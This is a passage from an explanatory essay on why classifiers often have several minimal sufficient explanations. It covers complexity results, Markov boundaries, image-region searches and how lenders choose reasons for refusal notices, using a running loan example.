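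Bassan, Amir and Katz overlook this in an example. They prove that the smallest set that shares a feature with every contrastive set of every input is the smallest global sufficient set. To illustrate, they suppose that the contrastive sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and give {2, 4} as the smallest such set. But {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} also share a feature with all three sets, which would contradict the uniqueness theorem. The theorem still holds, because under full support no classifier can have only those contrastive sets. Changing features 1 and 2 one after the other would show that one of them is contrastive by itself for some input.

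Minimal global contrastive sets, however, need not be unique. A set is globally contrastive if changing its features can flip the decision for every input. Under the loan rule, {income, savings} is such a set, because raising income always secures approval and lowering both always leads to refusal. The set {income, guarantor} also works. No single feature can flip the decision for every input, so both pairs are minimal.

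### What uniqueness does to the search

Bassan, Amir and Katz compare how hard it is to find explanations for one input and for all inputs. They study three kinds of models with yes/no features: free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees by letting branches merge; multi-layer neural networks with ReLU activation; and perceptrons, which have no hidden layers and compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold.

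In the table, "smallest set" means deciding whether a sufficient set with at most k features exists. A feature is redundant for one input if no minimal explanation of that input contains it.

| Model | Smallest set, one input | Smallest set, all inputs | Redundant feature, one input | Redundant feature, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision diagram | NP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial |
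| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Perceptron | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, and in coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof. The classes Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ are probably harder, because even checking a proposed answer can require solving an NP or coNP problem.

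Finding the smallest sufficient set for a single input of a neural network is hard because there are exponentially many candidate sets, and checking even one is coNP-complete. When the set must work for every input, uniqueness removes the need to search through the candidates, since greedy deletion always finds the smallest set. With n features, this takes n calls to a neural network verifier, although each call can still take exponential time.

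Decision diagrams also make global sufficiency easy to check. A set S is not globally sufficient if two paths through the diagram lead to different classes without requiring different values for any feature in S, because some pair of inputs then agrees on S but gets different decisions. Comparing all pairs of leaves is enough to check this for a decision tree, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

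For perceptrons, the order reverses, and the single-input problem is easier. With one input, we know how much each feature contributes to the total and how much the total could change if that feature varied. We can therefore fix the features that could shift the total most against the decision, until the remaining features can't change it. A committee's majority vote is a perceptron. If eleven members vote unanimously, any six votes form a smallest explanation, so finding one of the 462 is trivial.

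The global version has no fixed input from which to calculate the contributions. Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that this version is hard by a reduction from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of positive integers add up to a target T. They use the integers as weights, add one more feature with weight ½, and set the threshold at T + ¼. If the other features that are present add up to exactly T, the extra feature raises the total from just below the threshold to just above it. If they add up to any other integer, the total stays on the same side of the threshold with or without the extra feature. The extra feature is therefore redundant exactly when no selection of the integers adds up to T.

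For example, with weights 3, 5 and 9, the extra feature is redundant if T = 10 but matters if T = 12, because 3 + 9 = 12. One can try all eight selections of three weights, but the number doubles with each additional weight. So a unique global explanation can still be hard to find, while a single decision can have hundreds of explanations and finding one can be easy.

### When the set only has to work on average

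The strict global definition fails if a single pair of inputs breaks the rule. Bassan, Huang and Katz relax it by drawing inputs from a distribution and requiring that

E_x[ P_z( f(z) = f(x) given z_S = x_S ) ] ≥ δ

The left-hand side is the probability that the lender treats two applicants alike, where the first is drawn at random and the second is drawn from those with the same values on S. The set S is globally sufficient at threshold δ if this probability is at least δ.

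Suppose the three features of the loan rule are independent and each is 1 with probability ½. If S = {income}, two applicants with a high income always get the same decision. Applicants with a low income get the loan with probability ¼, so two of them get the same decision with probability (¼)² + (¾)² = 0.625. The average over both groups is 0.8125. The same calculation gives 0.531 for the empty set, 0.5625 for {savings} and for {guarantor}, 0.625 for {savings, guarantor}, and 0.875 for either pair that contains income. The minimal global sets then depend on the threshold:

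| Threshold δ | Minimal global sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| up to 0.531 | the empty set |
| above 0.531, up to 0.5625 | {income}, {savings}, {guarantor} |
| above 0.5625, up to 0.625 | {income}, {savings, guarantor} |
| above 0.625, up to 0.8125 | {income} |
| above 0.8125, up to 0.875 | {income, savings}, {income, guarantor} |
| above 0.875 | all three features |

Uniqueness disappears and returns several times as the threshold rises. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that the number of minimal sets can again grow in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n, using a majority vote as the example. If the votes are independent and fair, sets of the same size have the same probability of agreement, and each additional vote raises it. With eleven votes, one can therefore choose a threshold that every set of six meets and no set of five does, which gives 462 minimal global sets.

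Keeping another feature can lower the probability that one applicant's decision stays the same, but it never lowers the average over all applicants. Suppose a group of applicants with the same values on S gets the loan with probability p. Two random members of the group get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Splitting the group by another feature replaces p with two values whose weighted average is p. Since p² + (1 − p)² is convex, the average agreement after the split is at least as high as before. So if no single feature can be removed while keeping the set sufficient, no group of features can be either, and deleting features one at a time always ends at a minimal set.

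For decision trees with independent features, this lets Bassan, Huang and Katz find a minimal global set in polynomial time. No known algorithm can do the same for a single input. If the distribution is a dataset whose rows are equally likely, the global result extends to any model that computes its predictions in polynomial time, including neural networks. Their algorithm deletes whichever feature reduces agreement the least. On the loan rule with a threshold of 0.85, it has to choose between deleting savings and deleting the guarantor, because removing either one reduces agreement to 0.875. With a threshold of 0.6, it returns {income} and never reaches {savings, guarantor}.

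Uniqueness can fail even at δ = 1 when the distribution is a dataset. Bassan, Huang and Katz describe δ = 1 as the original, strict definition, but the two are equivalent only if the distribution has full support. Suppose that no two applicants in the data have exactly the same income or exactly the same savings. Either number then identifies the applicant and therefore the decision, so {income} and {savings} are each sufficient for every row. Any other feature whose values never repeat is also sufficient, whether or not the model uses it. Rounding the numbers into bands would make rows share values and remove these accidental explanations, but the result would then depend on the width of the bands.

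### Markov boundaries

Statisticians have long studied a similar question about outcomes rather than models. A set M of features is a Markov blanket of an outcome Y if, once we know M, the other features tell us nothing more about Y. In symbols,

Y ⊥ (all other features) | M

A minimal Markov blanket is called a Markov boundary. If Y is the output of a fixed classifier and every combination of feature values can occur, the Markov blankets are exactly the global sufficient sets, because the remaining features are uninformative only if the output does not depend on them. The definition of a Markov blanket also covers outcomes that the features do not determine, such as whether a borrower repays.

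Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) gives a condition for the boundary to be unique, the intersection property. For separate groups of features A, B and C, it states:

if Y ⊥ A | B ∪ C and Y ⊥ B | A ∪ C, then Y ⊥ A ∪ B | C

So if A is uninformative once we know B and C, and B is uninformative once we know A and C, then both are uninformative once we know C. This can fail for the two income entries, because each is uninformative once we know the other, but together they are informative about the loan.

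Strictly positive distributions, in which every combination of values has a positive probability, satisfy the property. When C is fixed, the first condition implies that changing A does not change the probability of any outcome, and the second implies the same for B. We can get from any pair of values (a, b) to any other pair (a′, b′) by changing A and then B, so the outcome probabilities are the same for both pairs. The intermediate pair (a′, b) corresponds to the mixed input and must be possible. The argument requires positive probability only for every combination of feature values, not for every outcome, so a deterministic lender who never refuses an applicant with a high income does not violate this requirement.

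Uniqueness follows as before. Let M and N be Markov blankets, and let A be the features only in M, B those only in N, and C those in both. B is uninformative once we know M, and A is uninformative once we know N. By the intersection property, A and B together are uninformative once we know C. The features outside M and N are also uninformative once we know M, so C is a Markov blanket. If M and N are minimal, both must equal C.

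Real data often violate the condition. *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) presents a family of algorithms called TIE* for finding all the Markov boundaries of an outcome. The procedure finds one boundary with a standard method, removes some of that boundary's variables from the data, and searches the remaining variables for another. It keeps the new set if it is also a Markov boundary in the complete data, then repeats the process with other removals. The paper compares TIE* with 26 other algorithms and variants on 15 datasets from several fields. Gene-expression data are a natural application, because genes that the cell regulates together can carry almost the same information about a disease.

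A unique boundary can also be impossible to recognise in a finite sample. If the two income entries differ for one applicant in a thousand, all four combinations of values may be possible, and the boundary may be unique. But about 37% of random samples of 1,000 applicants would include no applicant whose entries differ, and no statistical test could distinguish the two entries in those samples.

### One boundary and two explanations

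*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* connects the combined problem of sufficiency and necessity to conditional independence, and so seems to offer a route from Markov boundaries to unique explanations. Corollary 5.1 of Bharti and colleagues makes two assumptions. The model must output the true average outcome given the features, f(x) = E[Y | X = x], and the reference distribution must draw removed features conditional on the ones that remain. If S solves the combined problem for the input x with a combined gap of ε, then

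distance between E[Y | X = x] and E[Y | X_S = x_S] ≤ ε/α

distance between E[Y | X_R = x_R] and E[Y] ≤ ε/(1 − α)

These are the bounds of Lemma 4.1 in statistical terms. Under the two assumptions, averaging the model's output over the missing features gives the average outcome among cases with the same known feature values. If ε is small, adding the features outside S to those in S barely changes the expected outcome, and the features outside S alone give little information about it.

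Bharti and colleagues call these conditional independence relations, but they hold only for the values in one input. Proper conditional independence must hold for all values and, when outcomes are numerical, for the whole distribution rather than just the average. Suppose the three features in the loan rule are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let Y be the lender's decision. The only Markov boundary of Y is then {income, savings, guarantor}. Yet for the applicant (1,1,1), savings and guarantor add no information about Y once income is known, and income adds none once savings and guarantor are known.

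Savings and guarantor are uninformative given a high income but not given a low one, which statisticians call context-specific independence. Each of the applicant's two minimal explanations relies on an independence that holds only in her context, and the intersection property does not apply to such independences. The uniqueness of the Markov boundary therefore does not extend to explanations of single predictions. If the same set had to have a sufficiency gap of zero for every input, the minimal explanation would be the Markov boundary, which here contains all three features.

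The corollary also depends on how well the model matches the outcome. If a lender's model does not use the guarantor entry, the Markov boundary of its output excludes the guarantor, even if guarantors make repayment more likely. An explanation of that output would then be a poor guide to what predicts repayment.

### Known constraints between features

Impossible combinations of feature values can make a global set ambiguous, and they change the number of explanations for a single prediction. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, study features that obey known rules, such as "a person who is pregnant is a woman". One can account for these rules by checking sufficiency only on inputs that satisfy them.

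Every set that was sufficient before remains sufficient, since there are fewer inputs to check, but some minimal sets shrink and new ones can appear. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the classifier outputs 1 when feature 1 is 0, and ignores feature 2. For the input (0,0), the only minimal explanation is {1}. Suppose that feature 2 is always 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. If feature 2 is 0, feature 1 must then be 0 as well, so {2} becomes a second explanation.

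Constraints can also make an explanation unique. The previous section included a rule that outputs x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ otherwise. At (1,1,1) it has two minimal explanations, {1, 2} and {2, 3}. If feature 3 is always 1 whenever feature 2 is 1, then {2} alone guarantees the output, whatever the value of feature 1, and is the only minimal explanation.

The number of explanations can also be very large. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that depends only on the last of n yes/no features, with the constraint that this feature is 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others are. If every feature is 1, the last feature is an explanation, and so is any group of ⌊n/2⌋ others. Cooper and Amgoud count these groups as the number of ways to choose ⌊n/2⌋ features from n, but the choice is from only n − 1 because the last feature is excluded. For n = 11, there are 252 such groups, which makes 253 explanations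 in total.

Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to discard a sufficient set if another one covers all the same inputs and more. An explanation covers every possible input that has the values it mentions. In the example with 253 explanations, the last feature covers every input that any of the groups covers, and others too, so it is the only explanation left.

Under the constraint that everyone with high savings has a high income, the loan rule gives the approved applicant two minimal explanations, {income} and {savings}. {income} covers four possible inputs and {savings} covers two of those four, so only {income} remains. Without the constraint, {income} and {savings, guarantor} both remain, because {savings, guarantor} covers an applicant with a low income, whom {income} does not cover. The comparison removes an explanation when a constraint makes another explanation cover all of its inputs and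 more, but it keeps independent grounds for the same decision. When there are no constraints, it removes no minimal explanations.

Two entries that always agree cover exactly the same inputs, so comparing their coverage cannot rule out one in favor of the other or show which one the model uses. A representative has to be chosen by some other rule.

The comparison also takes a lot of computation. For a general classifier, checking that a set is sufficient is coNP-complete, but checking that no other sufficient set covers more is Π₂ᴾ-complete. Cooper and Amgoud therefore propose checking only the inputs in a sample. Finding an explanation then takes time at most proportional to m²n² for m inputs and n features, and requires only queries to the model.

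A sample works like a constraint that forbids every input it omits. Cooper and Amgoud illustrate this with the rule (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) and a sample of six inputs. For the input (1,1,1,1), the minimal explanations over all inputs are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The sample contains no input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so {1} replaces {1, 2} as a minimal explanation on the sample. Adding just the input (1,0,0,0) would show that {1} is not sufficient.

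Explanations from a sample can even contradict each other. In another of their examples, a classifier separates mammals from other animals. "Milks its young" explains why a mouse is classified as a mammal, and "lays eggs" explains why an eagle is not. Both explanations can hold throughout a sample without a platypus, but they contradict each other for a platypus, which milks its young and lays eggs.

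## Image classifiers, where several separate regions each suffice

A 224 × 224-pixel photograph, a common input size for image classifiers, has 50,176 features, so nobody can check every set of them. Researchers instead search for sufficient regions and count the ones they find. To test a region, they replace everything outside it with black, a blurred copy of the image or an average colour, and compare the classifier's output with the original prediction. This test is weaker than exact sufficiency because the replaced pixels take fixed values instead of varying, so a region that passes with black may fail with another replacement.

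If two sufficient regions share no pixels, there is more than one subset-minimal sufficient set, as with {income} and {savings, guarantor} in the loan rule, unless the fully hidden image also passes the test. The two regions don't have to be minimal themselves, which is useful because searches rarely guarantee minimality.

### Hiding each region and searching again

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for what they call sufficient input subsets. A set of features qualifies if the model's probability for the class is at least a threshold τ when every other feature has its average value. Their search has three steps:

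1. Start with the complete input and hide the feature whose loss leaves the probability highest. Repeat until every feature is hidden.
2. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the probability reaches τ. The restored features form the first set.
3. Hide that set permanently and repeat the first two steps with the remaining features. Stop when they no longer reach τ together.

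The first step deletes features greedily and continues after the probability falls below τ, because the probability can later rise back above it. For one handwritten 9, stopping at the first drop would have produced a larger set that is harder to interpret. Removing any single feature from a set that the full procedure returns makes the set insufficient, though removing several at once might not.

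For the loan rule, the search returns both {income} and {savings, guarantor} when the hidden features are drawn at random and the threshold is certain approval. Carter and colleagues describe the general pattern for a model that computes several scores, each from a separate group of features, where each score reaches τ only when its whole group is present. If the model outputs the largest score and the scores all differ, the search returns every group. If the model outputs the smallest score, the search returns a single set that contains all the groups.

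The collection is complete in the sense that the features outside it cannot reach τ, but it may not list every sufficient set. If eleven committee members vote unanimously and six votes are enough to pass a motion, the search takes six votes and stops because the other five are not enough. It returns one of 462 possible six-vote sets. The number of sets it finds can also depend on which it takes first. Suppose a rule approves anyone who has features 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, or 3 and 4. If the search takes {1, 2} first, it can still find {3, 4}, but if it takes {2, 3} first, only features 1 and 4 remain, and they are not sufficient.

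For images, Carter and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits, and a convolutional network that classified 99.1% of the test images correctly. They set τ at 0.7, which the network's top class reached for almost all of the 10,000 test images. They plotted the number of sets per image for each digit but did not state what share of images had more than one.

The same search found three separate groups of words in one beer review, each enough for a network to predict a positive aroma rating at τ = 0.85. It generally found only one sufficient set in each DNA sequence when networks predicted whether a certain protein would bind to the sequence.

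### Patches on a 7 × 7 grid

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each photograph into 49 square patches to narrow the search. They used VGGNet, a convolutional network, and the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. A region counted as sufficient if blacking out all the other patches left the class with at least 90% of its original probability.

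Even this coarse grid has 1,906,884 sets of five patches and about 8.2 billion sets of ten. Shitole and colleagues tried two ways to search a small part of them, both using a heatmap that ranks the patches by importance. A restricted search tested every combination of a given size from the ten highest-ranked patches. A beam search started from several one-patch regions and tried adding to each region, one at a time, the 15 highest-ranked patches it did not yet contain. It kept the best-scoring results and repeated the process until they reached the threshold. With a beam of 15 regions, the search compares at most 225 candidates of each size, which is about one in 8,500 of the five-patch sets.

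The table gives the share of images for which each search found one region or several. Their figures stop at five regions per image.

| Search | One region, no shared patches | Two to five regions, no shared patches | One region, up to one shared patch | Two to five regions, up to one shared patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted search | 87% | 11% | 79% | 13% |
| Beam of 3 | 84% | 13% | 65% | 26% |
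| Beam of 15 | 79% | 18% | 59% | 31% |

These shares conflict with the paper's main conclusion, that an image has on average about two explanations without overlap and about five if they may share one patch. For the beam of 15 without overlap, the paper reports an average of 1.87 and a most common value of 2. But if 79% of images have one region, the most common value is 1, and the listed shares give an average of about 1.2. The remaining 3% of images would have to average more than 20 separate regions to raise that to 1.87.

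The finding about region size does not depend on these counts. About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient region of ten patches (a fifth of the image) or fewer. Heatmap methods, which rank patches without searching combinations of them, found a sufficient region that small in only about half of the photographs.

### Did seeing several regions help people?

Shitole and colleagues also tested whether people understand a classifier better when they see more than one region. They designed a "structured attention graph", which starts from up to three sufficient regions with little overlap. Below each region, it shows what remains after removing one patch, then another, along with the classifier's confidence each time.

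Sixty engineering students each answered ten questions. For each question, they saw two versions of a photograph with different parts hidden and chose the one they thought the network would more confidently assign to the original class. A third of the students saw the graph, and the others saw one of two kinds of heatmap. Students with the graph averaged 8.6 correct answers, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for the two heatmap groups and 5 expected from guessing. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes the same task as one about images with multiple explanations, and reports accuracy of 57% without an explanation and 86% with the graph.

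This is good evidence that the graph helps, but weaker evidence that showing several regions does. The questions were about what happens when parts of the image disappear, which is what the graph displays. In a follow-up with 40 more students, some saw the sufficient regions without the graph below them, and they scored significantly lower than students who saw the full version. A fairer test of showing several regions would compare one region with several and give both groups the same information about removed patches.

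### A search that moves over the image

A fixed grid can miss a region that cuts across its patches. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, search at the level of pixels with a tool called MultEX. They also change the criterion. A region is sufficient if the classifier's top label stays the same, however low its probability. Their search runs as follows:

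1. Divide the image into large random pieces, test which ones affect the label, and divide those further. Repeat with different starting pieces and combine the results into a map of each pixel's estimated responsibility for the label.
2. Place a circular "searchlight" at random and show the classifier only the pixels inside it. If the label is wrong, widen the circle. If widening doesn't help, move it towards an area of higher average responsibility and start again from the original size.
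3. Once the label is right, hide everything again and restore the pixels inside the circle, most responsible first, until the label returns.
4. Repeat the search from other starting points, then keep the largest group of regions that do not overlap by more than a chosen limit.

The responsibility map is only a guide. Chockler and colleagues prove that finding a second explanation by exact search is no easier in the worst case than finding the first. They also describe an image version of the committee's unanimous vote in which the number of explanations reaches Sperner's bound.

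They ran MultEX on three standard networks and looked for up to ten non-overlapping regions in each image. The table shows the share of images with more than one region, calculated from their counts for about 3,900 photographs in a smaller version of the ImageNet validation set.

| Network | Same top label, any confidence | Same top label, at least 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92% | 48% |
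| ConvNeXt-large | 98% | 13% |
| ViT-B/32 | 31% | 5% |

ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, while ViT is a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The two convolutional networks normally have several sufficient regions per image when a region only has to preserve the label, with no confidence requirement. The average was about 3.4 regions for ResNet50 and 4.3 for ConvNeXt. ResNet50 also had more than one region for 80% of the photographs in Pascal VOC2012 and 84% of those in ECSSD.

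The confidence requirement changes the networks' ranking. ConvNeXt has the most images with several regions in the first column, but falls far behind ResNet50 in the second. Chockler and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt needs few pixels to choose a label but many to be confident in it.

They also ran the beam search from *One Explanation is Not Enough* with its 90% threshold. MultEX found several regions for more images than the beam search did with ResNet50 (48% against 30%), but for fewer with ConvNeXt (13% against 28%) and ViT (5% against 10%). The criteria differ slightly, because the beam search accepts a region even if another class scores higher. Still, the paper's general claim that MultEX finds more explanations holds only for ResNet50 here. On VGG19, a version of VGGNet, the beam search found several separate regions for 17% of images. That agrees with the 18% from the earlier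 experiment and is another reason to doubt the average of two.

MultEX is now part of ReX, an open-source explanation tool. In an example from the ReX documentation page *Multiple Explanations*, five searches of a peacock photograph produce four separate regions, one of them a small part of the tail. By default, a search that fails in one place now jumps to a random location instead of moving towards higher responsibility, so the default settings may not exactly reproduce the counts from 2023. ReX doesn't guarantee minimal regions. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) notes that ReX's regions are sufficient but might contain unnecessary pixels, although they average only 3% to 5% of the image.

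### Differences between networks

The number of sufficient regions depends on both the photograph and how the network was trained. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, applied a beam search of width five to 13 networks of similar size and accuracy. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs with the 7 × 7 grid and the 90% threshold. They blurred the hidden patches and counted overlapping regions separately.

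| Network | Average number of minimal regions | Average patches per region |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, older training | 6.76 | 7.28 |
| ResNet50-C2, modern data augmentation | 11.01 | 5.94 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 |
| Swin-T, a transformer | 8.90 | 8.01 |
| LeViT-256, a transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network | 12.59 | 5.50 |

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can handle hidden parts of an image. A "disjunctive" network reaches high confidence from any of several small combinations of patches, much as the loan rule approves either of two combinations. A "compositional" network adds up evidence from many patches, like the additive credit score, so losing one patch lowers its confidence only slightly. The type of normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values, had a large effect. In one modified ConvNeXt, the average number of minimal regions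 was 9.31 with batch normalisation and 6.60 with group normalisation, and accuracy did not suffer.

More recent studies compare the regions themselves across models. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) used ReX and found that larger models tend to have smaller and more spatially distinct sufficient regions, and that the networks ConvNeXt and EVA differ significantly from the rest. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) optimised soft masks for a small vision transformer and a small ConvNeXt. The two networks often had different sufficient regions, though the masks preserved their outputs about equally well. The paper suggests that sufficiency inherently depends on the architecture.

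Two networks can produce different masks for the same photograph even if they rely on the same evidence, because when several regions are sufficient, each optimisation can end at a different one. Showing each network the other's region tests for this. Carter and colleagues did so with two networks trained on handwritten digits and found that a set sufficient for one was typically not sufficient for the other, so those networks did rely on different evidence.

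Researchers have also changed the units of the search. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) replaces the square patches with superpixels, irregular pieces that follow the contents of the image, and collects as many minimal sufficient sets as a beam search can find. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts instead of pixels and covers five models, including CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. Researchers now also study multiplicity itself, as in *Let Me Explain, Again*, by Pilgrim and colleagues, published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research.

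All the networks in the two tables above date from 2022 or earlier. These counts are a poor guide to current vision models, because the training method alone made a large difference to the results for ResNet50.

### Why the counts differ so much

For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the average number of sufficient regions is 1.7, 3.4 or 6.8, depending on the experiment. Most of this variation probably comes from differences in how the experiments count regions.

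The permitted overlap has the most obvious effect on the number of explanations. Jiang and colleagues count two six-patch regions that share five patches as two explanations, but they would count as one if regions could share at most one patch. ReX measures overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two regions. The two six-patch regions have a coefficient of 10/12, or about 0.83. Requiring no overlap gives the clearest evidence against uniqueness, but it misses alternatives that share a part, as the committee's votes do.

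Lowering the threshold never reduces the largest possible number of separate regions, because every region that passed before still passes. When Chockler and colleagues ran the beam search on VGG19, the share of images with several regions rose from 17% at a threshold of 0.9 to 37% at 0.4 and 61% at 0.1. But at 0.1, only 20% of the regions gave the original class as the top label. The threshold also affects the size of the regions, and therefore how many fit in an image. MultEX regions covered about 8% of the image on average, so at most 12 of that size would fit. Regions from the beam search at 0.9 covered about 14%, so at most seven would fit.

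Which regions are sufficient also depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. Shitole and colleagues found small sufficient regions for more images when they blurred the hidden patches instead of blacking them out. They suspect that black patches create sharp edges, which lower the classifier's confidence. Carter and colleagues used average values instead of zeros because zeros affected the predictions more. A classifier assigns a top label even to a completely black image, so for any photograph with that label, the empty set is sufficient under the MultEX criterion.

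The search budget limits how many regions can be found. Widening the beam from 3 to 15 raised the share of VGGNet images with several separate regions from 13% to 18%, and the average search time from 11 to 28 seconds per image. Chockler and colleagues stopped at ten regions and describe images with more than six as rare, at about 1%, but the share in their own ConvNeXt counts is 7%. Each separate region that passes the test raises the lower bound on the number of minimal sufficient sets. Failing to find a second region is weak evidence that only one exists, because the search tries only a few thousand of the 2⁴⁹ combinations.

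More overlapping regions do not always raise that lower bound. For the loan rule, a search might return {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}, which both contain the same minimal set, {income}. One has to reduce overlapping regions to minimal ones before counting them.

### Redundancy, shortcuts and unnatural images

Chockler and colleagues compare image classifiers with people, who may be able to identify a peacock from its head or its tail alone. This comparison offers the most reassuring explanation for finding several sufficient regions, which is that more than one part of the object identifies it and the network has learned to use more than one. Such a network should also cope better when something hides part of the object.

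The same search can reveal a sufficient region that has little to do with the object. In one of their examples, ResNet50 labels a photograph of a tennis player "tennis racket". Two of the sufficient regions contain part of the racket, but another contains part of the player's shorts and produces a slightly higher probability for the label (0.25, compared with about 0.23). A method that returned only one of the racket regions would have missed the shorts. The network may have learned a shortcut, since rackets and tennis clothes often appear together in photographs.

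But 0.25 is a low probability, and it comes from an image that is almost entirely hidden. The network may respond unpredictably to such images, which were rare or absent in its training data. Chockler and colleagues argue that partly hidden images are valid because an object in front of a cat's ear does not change the pixels of its eye. That justifies treating the pixels as independent, but it does not establish that the output of a network trained on mostly visible objects is meaningful when 92% of the photograph is missing.

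*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) offers a way to distinguish shortcuts in the data from artefacts of masking. It describes networks that confidently classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset with 95% of each image hidden, although people could recognise nothing in the remaining pixels. It also reports that pixels near the border of ImageNet photographs are sufficient for both training and testing. A network trained only on such pixels has seen masked images throughout training, so its accuracy on new masked images cannot be an artefact of unfamiliar input. The pixels must carry information about the class, at least within that dataset.

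One could test a single region, such as the shorts, with less computation by changing what surrounds it. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* allows another image to serve as the filling, so one could place the shorts on a series of unrelated photographs. If "tennis racket" remained the top label on most of them, the shorts would be real evidence for the network. If it remained the top label only with a black filling, the result would reflect the filling more than the photograph, and the region should not count as a second explanation.

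## A refused loan, where someone must choose which reasons to state

Image researchers can display every sufficient region they find, but a lender usually explains a refusal in a short letter, so someone has to choose which reasons to include. The loan rule approves an application if income is high, or if savings are high and there is a guarantor. Suppose an applicant meets none of these conditions, so her input is (0,0,0) and the lender refuses her.

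### Two explanations of the same length

Low income doesn't guarantee refusal, because savings and a guarantor could make up for it. Refusal is certain only if income is low and at least one of the other two conditions also fails. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}. Both have two features, so choosing the smallest set doesn't give a unique answer here, although it did for the approved applicant.

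Income belongs to both sufficient sets, so it is indispensable, but it isn't sufficient on its own. Either a high income alone or high savings and a guarantor together would reverse the refusal. These two changes correspond to the minimal contrastive sets, which follow from the sufficient sets by hitting-set duality.

The table shows what the applicant can learn from each possible notice if she also knows how the lender chose the list.

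| Reasons in the notice | What she learns | What she does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| income (the indispensable feature) | a high income would have secured the loan | savings and a guarantor together would have secured it too |
| income, savings (a smallest sufficient set) | a guarantor would not have helped while both stayed low | a high income is enough alone, and savings help only with a guarantor |
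| income, guarantor (the other smallest set) | savings would not have helped without one of these | a high income is enough alone, and a guarantor helps only with savings |
| savings, guarantor (a contrastive set) | having both would have secured the loan | a high income would have secured it too |
| all three | no other entry on the form could have prevented the refusal | which changes would have been enough |

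She probably won't know how the lender chose the list, and may read any of these notices as a list of things to fix. Suppose she is retired on a fixed pension and receives the notice "income, savings". She can't raise her income, so she saves for two years and applies again. Her input is now (0,1,0), and the lender refuses her again because of her income and the missing guarantor. The missing guarantor was already part of an equally good explanation for the first refusal, though it looks like a new reason to her. She could only have got the loan with both savings and a guarantor, and neither of the two-item notices that include income lists both.

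Darwiche and Hirth (2020, *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*) reserve the word "because" for decisions with only one minimal sufficient set. By that standard, the lender can't truthfully tell this applicant that it refused her "because of" any list of features. It can say that the refusal would have stood even if she had had a guarantor, because of her low income and low savings. It can also say that the refusal would have stood even if her savings had been high, because of her low income and the missing guarantor. Each statement is correct because only one minimal sufficient set remains after the supposed change.

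### What lenders have to state

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Telling applicants that their credit score was too low isn't enough. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* describes two purposes of notices of refusal, making lending decisions more transparent and helping to protect applicants against discrimination.

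The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. When a credit-scoring system produced the refusal, the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

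The commentary does not define "principal", and the loan rule allows at least three readings of it. If a principal reason is an indispensable feature, the notice must list only income. If it is a member of whichever smallest sufficient set the lender found, the notice must list income and one other feature. If it is a member of any smallest sufficient set, the notice must list all three features, which is within the suggested limit of four. Even then, the lender need not tell the applicant that a high income alone would have been enough.

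The commentary also accepts more than one way of choosing reasons from a credit score. A lender may list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or those on which she fell furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to either of these. But the two approved methods can themselves disagree. Suppose a lender scores three factors, gives an applicant 10 points on each, and wants to state two reasons:

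| | Income | Savings | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of those who just passed | 25 | 30 | 22 |
| Applicant's shortfall | 15 | 20 | 12 |
| Average of all applicants | 32 | 24 | 28 |
| Applicant's shortfall | 22 | 14 | 18 |

The first method gives savings and income as the reasons, and the second gives income and years in job. The methods differ only in their reference distribution, which the lender may choose. Both also assume that each factor contributes points independently of the others, but under the loan rule, savings count only when there is a guarantor and income is low.

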